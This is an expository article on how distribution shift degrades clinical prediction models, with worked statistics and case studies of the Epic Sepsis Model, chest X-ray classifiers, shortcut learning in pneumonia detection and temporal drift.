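# Distribution Shift and Confidence Reporting in Clinical Machine Learning

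## Clinical prediction models and the kinds of shift they meet

A clinical prediction model is a rule, fitted to the records of past patients, that uses information about a new patient to estimate something not yet known. It may estimate a future event, such as whether the patient will develop sepsis (the organ failure that can follow an infection), or a present condition, such as whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung. In a machine-learning model, a computer finds the rule by searching for patterns in the data, often among more variables than a doctor could weigh by hand. The rule reflects the particular hospitals, machines and years that the data came from. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes when the model is used differs from the one in the training data. A model can then go wrong even if its code has no faults.

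Two kinds of commercial product make good examples. The Epic Sepsis Model comes from Epic Systems, a vendor of electronic health records, and Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Its second version takes in a patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medications, and every 15 minutes puts out a score from 0 to 100. Technically it is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble: a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it, whose outputs add up to the score. Each hospital picks a threshold, and a score above it sends an alert to the clinician. The right threshold differs a good deal from place to place. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective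 Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared four US health systems and found that catching 60% of sepsis cases took a threshold of 14 at one and 37 at another. (Each had also tuned the model to its own past patients, so the scores do not come from identical models.)

The other example is the chest X-ray classifier. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested one such product, hChestXR, in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*. It takes one frontal image and gives seven separate yes/no answers, for findings such as fluid around the lung, a nodule or a fracture. Several can be "yes" at once. Each answer is "yes" if its probability score is 0.50 or higher, but Basar and colleagues had only the answers, not the scores, which limited what they could measure.

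### Measures of accuracy

Let $X$ stand for the inputs, $Y$ for the outcome (1 if the patient has or will have the condition, 0 if not), $f(X)$ for the score and $\tau$ for the threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whose score exceeds the threshold, $P(f(X)>\tau \mid Y=1)$. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whose score is at or below the threshold, $P(f(X)\le\tau \mid Y=0)$. A doctor looking at an alert needs the reverse of sensitivity, the positive predictive value, which is the share of patients above the threshold who have the condition, $P(Y=1 \mid f(X)>\tau)$.

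Discrimination and calibration concern the whole range of scores. Discrimination is how well the score ranks patients with the outcome above those without it. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration is how well predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the outcome. Formally, perfect calibration means that $E[Y \mid f(X)=\alpha]=\alpha$ for every value $\alpha$ the model outputs.

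A model can lose calibration without losing any discrimination. Halving every predicted risk makes a calibrated model badly miscalibrated but leaves the ranking, and hence the AUROC, unchanged. Some scores are not risks at all. Dutta and colleagues note, for example, that a 60 from the sepsis model does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) explains why a shift can change a model's discrimination but not its calibration, or the reverse. Sensitivity, specificity and the AUROC depend on the distribution of patients' features given their outcome, $P(X\mid Y)$, whereas calibration depends on the distribution of the outcome given those features, $P(Y\mid X)$.

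### Deriving the shifts

Any joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits into two factors, and there are two ways to do it:

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

The first version describes which kinds of patients are seen and the risk each kind carries. The second describes how common the condition is and the characteristics of people with and without it.

Covariate shift changes $P(X)$ but not $P(Y\mid X)$. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe a model built on elderly patients and used on younger ones under the same diagnostic rules. Patients with the same findings have the same risk in both groups, so a model that estimated those risks correctly remains correct, as long as its training data covered the kinds of patient it is now used on. Van Amsterdam's proof does not guarantee this for patients outside that range.

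Concept shift changes $P(Y\mid X)$, so the same inputs imply a different risk. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its sepsis model (the first version of Epic's) because of spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that Covid-19 had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. The chair of the committee that decided to switch off the model co-wrote this letter.

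Prevalence shift changes $P(Y)$ and leaves $P(X\mid Y)$ alone. The example in Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, is seasonal influenza: more of the coughing patients have it in January, but the illness itself looks as it did in October. By Bayes' rule each patient's odds then change like this, with $\pi$ for the prevalence:

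$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(Y=1\mid X)}{P_{\text{new}}(Y=0\mid X)}=\frac{P_{\text{old}}(Y=1\mid X)}{P_{\text{old}}(Y=0\mid X)}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}.$$

The same cough therefore implies a higher risk in January. This resembles concept shift, and Dolin and colleagues list changes in prevalence among its causes. Separate names are still useful, because in a pure prevalence shift every patient's odds change by the same factor, which a hospital can calculate from the two prevalences. In other concept shifts, the risk may fall for feverish patients and stay the same for everyone else, so no single factor can correct the predictions.

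The size of the effect surprises people. An example is a sepsis alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, applied to 1,000 patients of whom 10% have sepsis and then to 1,000 of whom 2% do.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| True alerts (80% of these) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without sepsis | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of these) | 90 | 98 |
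| Positive predictive value | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |

The model and its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are unchanged, but a nurse used to nearly half of alerts being real now sees six false alerts for each real one. The model is also miscalibrated, because it still predicts 50% for a patient whose risk would have been 50% in the first setting but is about 16% in the second.

Real figures are close to these. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the Epic model at three hospitals around Boston. At a threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62%, specificity 87.6%, prevalence 3.3% and positive predictive value 14.5%. The paper's age groups also show where the arithmetic fails. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), yet the positive predictive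 value was lower in the older group (13.7% against 22.9%), the opposite of what prevalence alone would have predicted. $P(X\mid Y)$ differed between the groups. Specificity was 99.2% in the younger group but 67.8% in the older, presumably because older people without sepsis have more of the abnormal values that raise the score.

Whether $P(X\mid Y)$ or $P(Y\mid X)$ is more likely to stay the same depends on the direction of causation between $X$ and $Y$. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) develop this point for medical images in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. A collapsed lung causes its appearance on an X-ray, so $P(X\mid Y)$ is largely determined by anatomy and may stay the same at a hospital where collapsed lungs are rarer. Age and cholesterol help cause a heart attack years later, so in that case $P(Y\mid X)$ is more likely to stay the same. Van Amsterdam infers that when the mix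 of patients changes, diagnostic models should tend to keep their discrimination and lose calibration, and prognostic models should tend to do the reverse.

Published validations of cardiovascular models fit the claim about discrimination. The change in AUROC between the original study and later ones varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, and the data had no calibration figures, so the claim about calibration went untested. The sepsis score fits neither class, because age helps cause sepsis and fever results from it, so a hospital can't count on either discrimination or calibration to stay stable under shift.

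### Measurement, time and mixed cases

Acquisition shift is a change in how data are measured. Castro and colleagues represent it with a third variable, $Z$, for the patient's real anatomy, which the image $X$ measures imperfectly. A new scanner changes $P(X\mid Z)$, but the patients stay the same. In one case, a software update to mammography machines tripled the recall rate of an unchanged AI system, according to *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review from a working group of the UK medicines and devices regulator.

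Laboratory tests change too. Finlayson and colleagues explain in their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* that older tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, were positive almost only in heart attacks. The newer high-sensitivity tests are positive in a variety of conditions. For a model that uses "troponin positive" as an input, this change in measurement is also a concept shift.

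Drift is shift that occurs over time at one site, rather than between two sites. It can involve any of the factors, and it can happen gradually over years or overnight.

The kinds of shift probably occur together more often than not, as *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested another commercial X-ray classifier, built for adults, on 958 children. Part of the change was covariate shift, because the chests were smaller and younger. But a young child's thymus, a normal gland behind the breastbone, casts a shadow that would suggest an enlarged heart in an adult, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that it misled the software. If so, the same image implied a different risk in a child than in an adult. The AUROC was still high, at 0.94, but the best threshold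 on the product's 0–100 scale rose from 15 for adults to 44.5 for children.

Labels also depend on how the outcome is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital encounters and got incidences of 2.9%, 1.2% and 2.0%. Rotalinti and colleagues classify a changed sepsis definition as a change in the outcome's distribution. It is equally a concept shift, because the same inputs now carry a different probability of the label. Rotalinti and colleagues also warn that a fall in accuracy alone does not show which kind of shift caused it.

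### Causes inside the hospital

Nobody on a ward meets a probability factor. They meet a new scanner or a new billing rule, and Finlayson and colleagues sorted shifts accordingly, by cause, in the 2021 letter from which much of the clinical discussion starts. (The letter speaks of "dataset shift" only where the mismatch makes a system underperform. In the statistical sense a harmless mismatch is a shift too.)

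Their first group is technology, which covers measuring devices, record software and coding systems. When American health care switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the recorded prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories immediately changed by more than 20%. Another group is population and setting, which includes hospital mergers, new diseases and new treatments. For instance, the spread of statins left a cardiovascular risk model miscalibrated.

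The last group of causes is the behaviour of patients, doctors and billing departments. After the US agency that runs Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell. The lower mortality suggests that milder cases had entered the category, in which case $P(X\mid Y)$ changed along with the apparent prevalence. The causes therefore do not correspond one-to-one with the types of shift. Listing them is still useful because staff can notice a new billing code long before anyone can estimate a distribution.

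### Risk, and confidence in it

A predicted risk describes the patient, while confidence in that risk is how likely the figure is to be close to the truth. The result of a fair coin toss is as uncertain as it can be, but we can be almost entirely sure that the chance of heads is 50%. Conversely, a model may predict a reassuring 2% risk for a patient unlike anyone in its training data, when there is very little reason to trust that figure.

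Product descriptions tend to treat a classifier's score as a measure of its certainty. Agarwal and colleagues write that the 0–100 score of their X-ray classifier reflects "the certainty of the AI tool". One of their patients was a ten-year-old with a history of Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, in the first rib. The software marked the right area, gave it a score of 73%, and labelled it consolidation, fibrosis and nodule, because bone tumour is not among its ten possible findings. The area was abnormal, but the score did not indicate that the case lay outside the product's range.

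*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes this as a general weakness of machine-learning systems, which can be poor at recognising a relevant change in context and keep making wrong predictions confidently. Some methods compute a separate confidence for each patient, but they also rely on the old data, so a shift can make both the confidence and the predicted risk unreliable.

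### Once the model is in use

During development, every case has a known outcome, so testing reveals a bad model. On the ward, a model affected by shift produces no error message. In the study by Dutta and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, the sepsis model treated a missing entry for oxygen delivery as room air, which is a sensible default. But if a software update emptied that field, the model would treat patients on oxygen as if they were breathing room air, and it would still produce a plausible score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes.

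The outcomes that would reveal a model's decline come late or not at all. Castro and colleagues point out that images from daily practice have no verified diagnosis, and in dermatology, biopsy results exist only for lesions that already looked suspicious. Dolin and colleagues describe the usual checks as manual and sporadic, and note that averages can hide a failure in one group of patients, so serious harm may occur before anyone notices the decline.

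Clinicians act on a model's output, which changes the outcomes used to evaluate it. Early antibiotics after an alert may prevent the predicted sepsis, and the alert then counts as false. But the criteria that Wong and colleagues used define sepsis partly by whether someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to do both is more likely to count as correct.

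## How models fail at a new hospital or on new equipment

Developers usually test a model on patients it has not seen from the same hospitals as its training data, which is called internal validation. External validation uses patients from other hospitals, and the results are usually worse, though by widely varying amounts. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, compares internal and external results across six studies. One model's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. Another kept its sensitivity of about 85% on a new group of older trauma patients, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so false alarms among patients without the condition became five times as common.

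Many models never undergo this test. Only 18.8% of the studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) included it.

### Patients, machines and records

A new hospital tends to differ in its patients, machines and record-keeping all at once, so a drop in a model's accuracy seldom has a single cause.

A difference in disease prevalence alone makes a model's probabilities less accurate but doesn't change how well it ranks patients by risk. A sicker population can worsen the ranking too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the first version of Epic's model at nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and mid-2022. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. According to the researchers,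 this is because very ill patients can look septic when they are not. They suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, where sepsis may be rarer.

A new scanner can make an image classifier less accurate because the classifier works on pixel values, which depend partly on the scanner. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a Dutch study of 107 patients at three centres with scanners from three manufacturers. Models that separated high-grade from low-grade prostate cancer had a mean AUROC of 0.75 internally and 0.54 externally, which is close to chance. The review attributes the drop to the scanners, but the centres presumably had different patients too, and the study was small.

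A cleaner test is to scan the same material again on another machine. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (2025) did this for a model that detects a lung cancer biomarker in microscope slides. The AUROC was 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884 on three makes of scanner, for largely overlapping sets of slides from one health system. At two other institutions it was 0.772 and 0.808. So a change of scanner made almost no difference to this model, while a change of hospital cost it up to a tenth of a point of AUROC. (Those two institutions supplied only 95 and 76 slides, so the size of the drop is uncertain.)

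Health-record models depend on whether and when clinicians order tests. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model gives unreliable scores in the first hour of a visit unless a complete blood count is available, and hospitals differ in how fast they get one. Wong and colleagues had to exclude patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Georgia and 30.1% at the University of Michigan. The model had no usable score for them before sepsis began, and the published AUROC does not count them as misses.

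A test order also reveals what a doctor suspects. Doctors often order a lactate blood test, for example, when they are worried about sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The model's precision rose, so the restriction may also have changed the mix of patients. A model that relies on such clues will do worse at a hospital whose doctors order tests later or for other reasons.

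### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that predicts the outcome in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Chest tubes are a well-known example. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so a network can score well at detecting collapsed lungs by finding tubes, and then miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is still the clearest demonstration of how models fail at a new hospital, though its network is now dated. Its 158,323 chest X-rays came from three sources: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of Indiana hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Zech and colleagues trained the same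 type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, and used the Indiana images only for testing.

| Training data | AUROC, internal test | AUROC, the other large hospital | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network scored 0.931 on the two hospitals' images combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The higher combined score therefore doesn't show that pooling the data made the network better at either hospital.

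The AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. Given the two prevalences, about 73% of the pairs in the pooled test set match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it. A model can rank all of these pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a model that ranked each X-ray solely by its hospital's pneumonia rate and achieved an AUROC of 0.861.

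A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. Another network identified without error whether a Mount Sinai image came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used portable machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored one manufacturer's images with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they later inspected the images manually. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for one hospital could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

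To test whether unequal prevalence causes the problem, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but the rate at each hospital varied. With 5% at both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it was 0.899 internally and 0.641 in Indiana. Across all five sets, models that did better on internal data did worse in Indiana.

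Calibration worsened much more than ranking. A calibration slope of 1 means observed frequency rises in step with predicted risk. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model on NIH images and 10.4 for the NIH model on Mount Sinai images. Some of that gap comes from the labels, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

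### The Epic Sepsis Model since 2021

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, a University of Michigan team published an external validation covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of flagged patients went on to have sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Only 7% of the sepsis patients were flagged by the model and had not received timely antibiotics from their doctors.

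Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, co-author Karandeep Singh explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to the government's and removed scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he did not consider its definition the clinically meaningful one. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a statement from Epic, which replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it produces fewer false positives. That is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more than 67% of cases, and it cannot change the AUROC.

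The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that, in records of 77,000 inpatients, the tool's first version could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. One probable reason is that it used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could mean only that a doctor already suspected infection.

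Epic released the second version, which hospitals can tune locally, in 2022. Wong and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the 2021 study, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, with the old version running silently on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time, Epic's own figures (0.83 to 0.86) fell within the range that outside researchers found.

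| Health system | Sepsis incidence | AUROC, second version | Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 2.2% | 0.92 | 20% |

The two sites with the lowest AUROC are the referral centres, which treat the most complex patients. Wong and colleagues also suspect that the model is better at spotting infections patients arrive with than those that develop during a long stay. False alerts remain a burden at every site, as staff would have to evaluate between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

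Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version without local tuning and got an AUROC of 0.86. That figure, like most in this literature, uses one score per hospital stay. For patients with sepsis it is the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it is the highest of the whole stay. Ward staff can't choose scores this way because they don't know in advance who will develop sepsis or when. When Tuttle and colleagues instead tested each hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. When they also silenced repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

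Dutta and colleagues trained the model on about 250,000 of their own encounters and got 0.84 for individual scores over the same eight-hour horizon. Local training may explain part of the difference, but the two teams also calculated their results differently. Even after local training, the average gap between score and observed frequency was 5 percentage points at best, in a population where 2.9% had sepsis.

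### Models that transferred well

The best counterexample is Sepsis Watch, a neural network developed at Duke University in North Carolina. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio. Its training data came from patients seen in 2014 and 2015, while the Ohio visits took place during the pandemic, in 2020 and 2021. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, compared with 0.882 in the original internal validation.

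Several things probably helped. The Ohio test used the sepsis definition developed at Duke, which avoided the kind of mismatch that caused much of Epic's 2021 gap. That definition relies on vital signs and laboratory values that the model also takes as inputs, so part of the task is the same everywhere. The test also covered only the first 36 hours after arrival at an emergency department, where septic patients stand out because most others are not very ill.

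Performance varied more between sites than the AUROCs suggest. The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* also reports the sensitivity at each site when 20% of alerts are correct. It was 76% at the largest department but only 27% at the standalone department with the AUROC of 0.960.

Varied training data probably help too, but models trained on them can still fail. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) reports a competition in which 41 models outlined brain tumours on scans at 32 institutions on six continents. Most models matched the reference outlines about as closely as human experts match one another, but results were clearly worse at several institutions. Even the top-ranked model failed on some cases from institutions that had supplied its training data.

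Developers can also deliberately remove the site-specific cues. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) describes a voice-analysis study in which doing so made the model less dependent on the recording centre but could lower its internal accuracy. A hospital that compares products by their internal results may therefore choose the one that relies most on these cues.

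### Averages and subgroups

An overall AUROC can hide a failure in the patients who matter most, for the same reason that Zech's pooled figure was misleading. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up 74% of the sepsis cases. AUROC measures how often a model ranks a patient with sepsis above a patient without it, across all such pairs. Most people in the data went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis, so about half of the pairs compare an admitted patient with sepsis to someone well enough to go home, which is an easy comparison. Only 15% of pairs compare two patients admitted through the emergency department.

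If the model ranked those admitted patients no better than chance at a new hospital, and everything else stayed the same, the overall AUROC would fall only from 0.89 to about 0.85, and few people would see that as a failure.

Age has a similar effect in Tuttle and colleagues' data. The overall AUROC was 0.86, but it was 0.75 for patients over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases. The same model could have a much lower overall AUROC at a hospital with older patients, even if its performance within each age group stayed the same.

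### Whether one more site is enough

A good result at one outside hospital doesn't prove that a model generalises. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, neither single-hospital model did significantly worse at Indiana than on internal data, but each did significantly worse at the other large hospital. If the study had used only Indiana for its external test, both models would have passed.

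A large sample at the extra site does not solve this. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the margin of error at each health system was only about 0.01, but the AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. If those four systems were a random sample of American hospitals, a standard 95% prediction interval for a fifth would run from about 0.62 to 0.97. With only one site, there is no way to estimate the spread between sites.

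Data from more hospitals helps if developers test on each hospital in turn, using a model trained only on the others. If they instead pool the images from all hospitals and split them at random, the test measures performance at hospitals the model was trained on, not at a new one.

The most relevant evidence for a hospital about to start using a model comes from its own patients, and Wong and colleagues recommend this kind of local validation. But the results can be imprecise when few patients have the disease. Indiana had 3,807 X-rays, but only 39 showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the NIH model's AUROC ran from 0.64 to 0.81. A small hospital might need years to collect enough cases to tell a good model from a mediocre one, and by then its patients and equipment may have changed.

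## How models degrade over time and through their own use

A model that passes a hospital's own validation can still get worse there. Medical codes, tests, treatments and patients keep changing after the validation ends, while the model usually stays the same. Once staff act on the model's predictions, their actions also change the data.

### Changes in coding and record-keeping

The American switch from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases abruptly changed how often many diagnoses were recorded, and may also have made mortality models less accurate. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, used MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, with 239,246 admissions between 2008 and 2019. For each year they trained models to predict death in hospital from patients'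 demographics and coded diagnoses and procedures, then tested those models on all 12 years. The models did best when the training and test years were on the same side of the switch.

The distribution of codes changed (covariate shift), and so did the relation between codes and death (concept shift). Both shifts occurred even though the researchers had grouped the codes into broad chapters meant to match across editions. After the switch, for instance, cardiovascular procedures became rarer in the records and imaging became more common. The death rate stayed stable, so there was no prevalence shift.

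Whether the codes caused the drop is less certain. The break appeared in 2014, a year before the actual switch, and MIMIC-IV blurs admission dates to protect privacy, so a year can be off by one. The statistical test checked whether grouping the 12 years by their data gave the same two groups as grouping them by model performance. Any two quantities that drifted steadily over the period would probably also split the years into an early half and a late half.

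Most changes in record-keeping are harder to notice than a new set of codes. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large health organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds. System A predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, System B predicts sepsis, System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D uses CT and MRI measurements to predict an adverse outcome within 30 days.

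| System | AUROC: validation | First 6 months | Later | Calibration slope: validation | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too spread out, so the actual differences in risk between patients are smaller than the predicted ones. The falling slopes were associated much more with missing and late inputs than with changes in patient demographics. In Systems A and B, the models increasingly ran without recent vital signs, laboratory results that were still pending, and form fields that staff had not yet filled in. If a blood result arrives an hour later than it used to, the patient is no healthier, but the model now has to calculate the patient's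 risk without that result.

Kopanitsa reports associations, and about two years of monthly figures per system can't show that missing data caused the decline. All four systems come from one organisation, which may have had unusual problems with its records.

### Why calibration often fails first

In the first six months, the AUROC of Systems A and B fell by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes fell by 0.13. This makes sense because the AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Suppose a patient with inputs $x$ had a risk of $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ when the model was built, and the risk later becomes

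$$p_{\text{new}}(x)=g\big(p_{\text{old}}(x)\big),$$

where $g$ is any increasing function. The patients at highest risk are still the same people, so a model that ranked them correctly still does, although every probability it gives may be wrong. A new treatment that halves everyone's risk of death would have this effect.

Many changes in a hospital work roughly like this, because better care or a change in how often staff record a diagnosis tends to move most patients' risks in the same direction. The AUROC falls substantially only if the change alters how patients rank by risk or if the model loses information it needs to tell patients apart. The ranking can change, for example, when a treatment helps one high-risk group much more than another.

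Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury that fits this explanation. The models' discrimination remained stable, but their calibration worsened as the frequency of kidney injury and its relation to the predictors changed.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) tested a model that predicts on arrival which emergency department patients the hospital will admit. The model was trained on data from 2016 and 2017, then run unchanged on data from 2018 to 2023. Its mean AUROC was 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 in training, but the average daily error in the predicted number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The bed forecast got worse even though the model still ranked patients well, because the forecast depends on the size of the probabilities and not only on their order. Most of the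 deterioration happened between 2020 and 2022, during the pandemic.

Calibration does not always fail first. System D lost more discrimination than any of Kopanitsa's other systems, while its calibration slope fell the least. Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, also found a clearer decline in discrimination than in calibration. They trained five kinds of model to predict death in hospital after heart surgery, using UK operations from 2012 to 2016, and tested them on operations from January 2017 to March 2019. The two periods covered 227,087 adults, of whom 2.8% died.

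Every model's AUROC declined over the 27 months. The drop, based on fitted trend lines, was about 0.04 for the neural network, 0.025 for logistic regression, 0.02 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.01 for a random forest. The calibration of logistic regression did not change significantly, and the neural network's average calibration error grew by only about 0.1 percentage points. But that measure is not very sensitive when deaths are this rare. A model that predicted twice every patient's true risk would be off by less than 3 percentage points on average.

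The declines were real but small, at least over two years. Several of the sharper drops coincided with sudden changes in the mix of planned and emergency operations, which suggests that changes in the patients caused them rather than the age of the models.

### Models that stayed stable

Some models hardly decline. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury that were built at each of two German hospitals and tested on later patients, up to 2021. No model's AUROC differed significantly between any two years, even during the pandemic. At one of the hospitals, a specialist heart and diabetes centre, the sepsis model missed fewer cases during the pandemic than before it, whereas Michigan had to switch its sepsis model off.

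At the other hospital, a community hospital, the workload from alerts grew even though the AUROC was stable. The share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although 1.7% of patients had sepsis in both years. The rise began before the pandemic. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think it probably came from the growing number of observations in each patient's record, which presumably created more opportunities for an alert. Net benefit, a measure that weighs correct alerts against false ones, did not change significantly.

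Calibration at this hospital shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. This may be because the sepsis and delirium labels came from discharge codes, which change with coding practice, while the kidney injury labels came from fixed clinical criteria.

This is good evidence that decline is not inevitable, but the test was easier than real use. The researchers evaluated each model at the end of the stay, when the record was complete, and used past records, so nobody could act on the predictions. Most of the researchers work for Dedalus, a health software company. Guan and colleagues describe a less favourable case, in which a set of models predicting hospital mortality in Maryland remained effective for more than a year and then gradually declined.

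A much bleaker figure comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They combined four common types of model with 32 datasets and found degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations. For each combination they ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each of these they picked a random date $t_0$, trained a model on the preceding year, and tested it on data from $dT$ days later. They then compared its mean squared error (MSE) with its error at the time of training:

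$$E_{\text{rel}}(dT)=\frac{\text{MSE}(t_0+dT)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)}.$$

A value of 2 means that the error has doubled.

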